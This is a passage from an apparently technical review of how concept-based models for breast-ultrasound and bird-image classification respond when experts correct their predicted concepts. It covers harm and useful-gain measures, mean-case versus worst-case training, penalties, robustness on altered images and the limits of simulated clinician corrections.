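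Correcting only the wrong values may also have distorted the ranking of lesions. If the model correctly rated one lesion's margin as suspicious with a probability of 0.70, that value stayed at 0.70. If it missed an equally suspicious margin on a second lesion, the correction raised that value to 0.99, which gave the second lesion a higher cancer score.

Lai and colleagues measured how strongly a model should respond to a correction. They multiplied the change that a correction makes to the diagnosis score by a constant, then looked for the constant that gave the best predictions. A value of 1 would mean the model already responds by the right amount. Across 24 models trained on the BUS-BRA ultrasound images, the median constant was 0.27, so a correction typically moved the score almost four times as far as it should have.

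Bird models without a side channel also overreacted to corrections. When Lai and colleagues corrected one concept at a time, the median was 0.41 for independent training, 0.16 for sequential training and 0 for joint training. The median of 0 means that even a weakened correction made the joint models' predictions worse on average. Joint training also encourages leakage the most, but the experiment did not test whether leakage was the cause. The joint and sequential models were also still improving when training stopped.

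### Harm and useful gain

Corrections can make predictions worse for some patients even when the average improves. Lai and colleagues therefore compare each prediction before and after a correction and count the increases and decreases in loss separately. They use the logarithmic loss described earlier, measured in nats. A prediction that gives each of two diagnoses a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats, and one that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 100% has a loss of 0.

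Harm *H* is the average increase in loss, counting every decrease as zero. Useful gain *G* is the average decrease, counting every increase as zero. Together they account for the whole effect of a correction:

$$\text{loss after} = \text{loss before} + H - G$$

*H* differs from the intervention harm of Verghese and colleagues, which is the net change over all patients. A correction that improves the diagnosis for most patients but makes it much worse for a few can have a negative intervention harm and still have a large *H*.

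Suppose three models each receive the same correction for two lesions. The second model starts with the same predictions as the first, but the correction shifts its log-odds half as much. The third ends with the same predictions as the first but starts with a worse one for lesion 2. The numbers are invented.

| | First model | Weaker response | Worse start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1: probability of the right diagnosis | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
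| Lesion 2: probability of the right diagnosis | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Average loss before | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.602 |
| Harm | 0.067 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Useful gain | 0.235 | 0.144 | 0.312 |
| Average loss after | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.290 |

The second model, which responds more weakly to corrections, has less than half the harm of the first, but its diagnoses after correction are worse. A model that ignored corrections altogether would have no harm. The third model, which starts with worse diagnoses, also has none, because the probability of 0.70 that was a setback for the first model is an improvement for this one. A developer who chose the model with the least harm would pick the third, although its corrected diagnoses are no better than the first model's and its uncorrected ones are worse.

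### The audit on breast ultrasound

Lai and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained models. They used 199 groups of images from a private hospital collection, 452 images from the public BUSI collection and 732 cases from BUS-BRA. Their concept embedding models (CEMs) predicted the six fields of the expert form and then whether the lesion was malignant.

The researchers compared two ways of training a model for corrections, both of which consider many possible corrections of each training image. Mean-case training minimises the average loss over those corrections, while worst-case training minimises the largest loss, which should make the model cautious. They trained 336 models in total, using both methods on each collection, each pair and all three together, with four ways of splitting the images and six random starting points.

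Lai and colleagues then tested every model on all three collections, which gave 21 comparisons between the two kinds of training. Each comparison averaged over all 62 partial corrections, those that changed one to five of the six fields. To keep differences in starting predictions from affecting the result, they gave both models the mean-case model's starting score, then added each model's response to the corrections.

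Worst-case training lowered the harm in all 21 comparisons. It also lowered the useful gain by more each time, so the predictions after correction were always worse. The table shows the results, in nats, for models trained and tested on the same collection.

| | Hospital collection | BUSI | BUS-BRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, mean-case | 0.0216 | 0.0553 | 0.1013 |
| Harm, worst-case | 0.0135 | 0.0351 | 0.0622 |
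| Useful gain, mean-case | 0.0427 | 0.1129 | 0.2187 |
| Useful gain, worst-case | 0.0254 | 0.0739 | 0.1456 |
| Net improvement, mean-case | 0.0211 | 0.0576 | 0.1174 |
| Net improvement, worst-case | 0.0119 | 0.0388 | 0.0834 |

On BUS-BRA, worst-case training reduced the harm by 0.0390 nats and the useful gain by 0.0731 nats. Corrections still improved the average prediction in every column. With mean-case training on BUS-BRA, the net improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right diagnosis from 0.50 to about 0.56. But in all three collections, harm cancelled about half of the useful gain.

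For one benign lesion from BUS-BRA, for example, correcting the shape or the margin improved the worst-case model's prediction only about half as much as the mean-case model's. Correcting the calcifications made both predictions worse by about the same amount.

Lai and colleagues also tested correcting two fields per case, choosing between the two kinds of model either by harm or by the loss after correction. On BUS-BRA, with linear heads and a shared start, corrections fixed 2.6 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 cases when the model was chosen by harm rather than by the loss after correction. They also turned 0.7 fewer right diagnoses into wrong ones, which only partly offset the smaller number of fixes.

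### What the comparisons leave uncertain

The 21 comparisons reuse the same models and images, so they aren't 21 independent confirmations. Nine of them tested a model on a collection it had not trained on. In seven of those nine, the mean-case model's uncorrected AUROC was below 0.65, so those seven show how corrections affect models that could barely diagnose the new images. The results also depended on chance in training. On the hospital collection, worst-case training did better from two of the six random starting points.

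A hospital also can't use a shared starting score to choose between complete models. Before correction, the worst-case models had slightly higher AUROCs than the mean-case models in all three same-collection tests. The result reversed with a non-linear head on BUS-BRA when Lai and colleagues adjusted both models to equal harm and used the worst-case model's starting score instead.

The starting point mattered even more in a comparison of an ordinary CEM with a version trained to make better use of corrections. When both started from the CEM's predictions, the second model's response to corrections was less useful. It had a much lower loss after correction when it started from its own predictions, but nearly all of that advantage existed before any correction. The CEM's uncorrected loss on BUS-BRA was 0.98 nats, worse than giving every case a 50% probability, so it was often confidently wrong.

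The models were also poor at recognising the findings in BUS-BRA. The extra loss from worst-case training came from cases where the mean-case model got at most two thirds of the fields right. The difference was inconclusive in cases where it got more right, so the result might not hold for a model with a good concept encoder.

Lai and colleagues reserved 146 BUS-BRA cases for one independent test and adjusted both models to equal harm on the development data. Worst-case training again gave a loss 0.0083 nats higher after correction, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0014 to 0.0206. Because the interval includes zero, the test neither confirmed nor contradicted the main result.

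### Why removing all harm would be a mistake

Even an ideal correction makes some predictions worse. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, but only 10% of lesions with a smooth, well-defined (circumscribed) margin are. A model that can't detect the margin gives each lesion a 50% chance of malignancy. A radiologist then marks 100 lesions as circumscribed, and the model correctly lowers the chance to 10% for each. The prediction improves for the 90 patients with benign lesions but gets worse for the ten with cancer.

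The average loss falls by 0.368 nats, from 0.693 to 0.325, which is a useful gain of 0.529 minus a harm of 0.161. The model could avoid this harm only by keeping its prediction at 50% for all 100 lesions, which would also eliminate the gain.

The monotonic penalty of Verghese and colleagues applies to every individual prediction that gets worse, including predictions like those ten. Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with 80 sets of concepts. In all 80, the penalty reduced the largest harm from a partial correction but worsened the predicted probabilities, whether they corrected none, some or all of the concepts.

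The extra loss was about 0.011 nats, roughly what results when the probability of the right species falls from 0.500 to 0.495. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only harm and accuracy would have missed the extra loss.

The penalised models appeared to reduce harm mostly because their predictions were worse before correction. Their loss was 0.0111 nats higher than the unpenalised models' before correction and 0.0069 nats higher after the most harmful partial corrections. Harm is the loss after correction minus the loss before, so it fell by 0.0042 nats even though both predictions were worse. Lai and colleagues could match the penalised models' largest harm from partial correction by multiplying the unpenalised models' response to corrections by a constant, typically 0.13, which also gave better predictions at every stage.

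They suggest the penalty reduces useful gain because it counts individual losses even from corrections that help on average. On the training images, 83% of the remaining penalty came from such corrections.

These results used the penalty weight of 100 from the original experiment. A weight of 3 achieved 28% of the harm reduction without detectably worsening the partly corrected predictions, so a mild penalty may still be worthwhile on birds. On BUS-BRA, a penalty weight of 1 increased harm by about 0.054 nats. Rescaling both models' responses largely removed that difference, which again suggests that the strength of the response mattered most.

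### Images unlike the training data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for noisy or unfamiliar images, where the encoder is more likely to be wrong. After a correction, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. In the earlier example with findings C and U, an ideal classifier that knows only C is 75% accurate. If a model fell below 75% after a clinician entered the true C, the clinician would do better to ignore the model and diagnose from C.

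Leakage poisoning makes many models with leakage fail this test on altered images, because a correction leaves their extra values unchanged. Altering the images can greatly reduce accuracy even before anyone corrects the model. With a quarter of the bird attributes as concepts, a CEM identified 74.4% of the birds in ordinary photographs but 24.1% after the researchers turned 5% of the pixels into black or white specks. The accuracy of MixCEM, their design that reduces leaked information when a concept prediction is uncertain, fell from 74.5% to 29.7%.

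MixCEM's main advantage appeared after corrections. It usually met the minimum standard on noisy images, unlike the other models that make up for missing concepts. It also responded better to corrections on blurred, low-resolution and distorted images. The exceptions were mainly CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose concept labels came from a vision-language model, and briefly the celebrity photographs. The researchers suspect that noisy concept labels caused both exceptions.

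MixCEM doesn't always recover the accuracy it has on ordinary images. It also can't help when an image is too poor for the expert to judge the finding, because the expert then has no correction to enter and the misleading information may stay in the model.

Shortcuts cause a similar problem. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. Without corrections, their concept bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the same images to test corrections in models given only some of the concepts. With every concept corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher than that of the CEM variant trained for corrections.

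None of these experiments used medical images. The closest evidence comes from the audit by Lai and colleagues, which tested CEMs on ultrasound collections that the models had not been trained on. A mean-case model trained only on the hospital collection had an AUROC of 0.537 on BUS-BRA, close to chance. Corrections then produced a useful gain of 0.510 nats and a harm of only 0.086. However, a model that starts near chance has a great deal to gain, and these figures don't show that its corrected diagnoses were good enough to use.

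### Clinicians instead of stored labels

Koh, Bunnell, Lai and their colleagues simulated corrections on existing images. None of their studies was prospective or had clinicians correct a model while reading new scans. In 2020, Koh and colleagues called for studies with people. Lai and colleagues note that their audit still leaves out which findings a reader chooses to check, how much the reader trusts the model and how much effort checking takes.

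Real corrections would probably be less consistent than stored ones. In Bunnell and colleagues' study, the radiologist who supplied the corrections had also labelled the training images, so the model had already learned that reader's idea of an irregular margin. When a second radiologist labelled some of the same lesions, their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 for margin, 0.57 for orientation and 0.31 for posterior features. A hospital using the model would have many readers, each with slightly different standards. Seeing the model's prediction could also make a reader less likely to notice a spiculated edge that the model had missed.

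A clinician also has limited time. Skirzyński and colleagues propose asking people to check the findings most likely to change the prediction. For routine tasks that a model can partly automate, they subtract the cost of checking from the work saved:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of cases automated} - \text{average share of concepts checked}$$

If a model handled 70% of scans after readers had checked an average of one finding in five, it would save 50% of the work. This calculation assumes that every finding takes the same time to check, but it can be adjusted for findings that take different amounts of time.

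For models that support an expert's decision, Skirzyński and colleagues compare accuracy after correction with the accuracy of an ordinary network, which nobody can correct. The same comparison makes Bunnell and colleagues' result less certain. Their corrected linear model had an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.850 for the ordinary network, but with the stricter test of lesion location the scores were closer, at 0.885 and 0.876.

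Comparing the corrected model with the clinician working alone is equally important. On BUS-BRA, the experts' margin labels alone reached an AUROC of 0.803, while the mean-case model's uncorrected diagnoses reached 0.714. Much of the improvement from correcting such a model may therefore come from the expert's reading of the image, which the expert would have made without the model.
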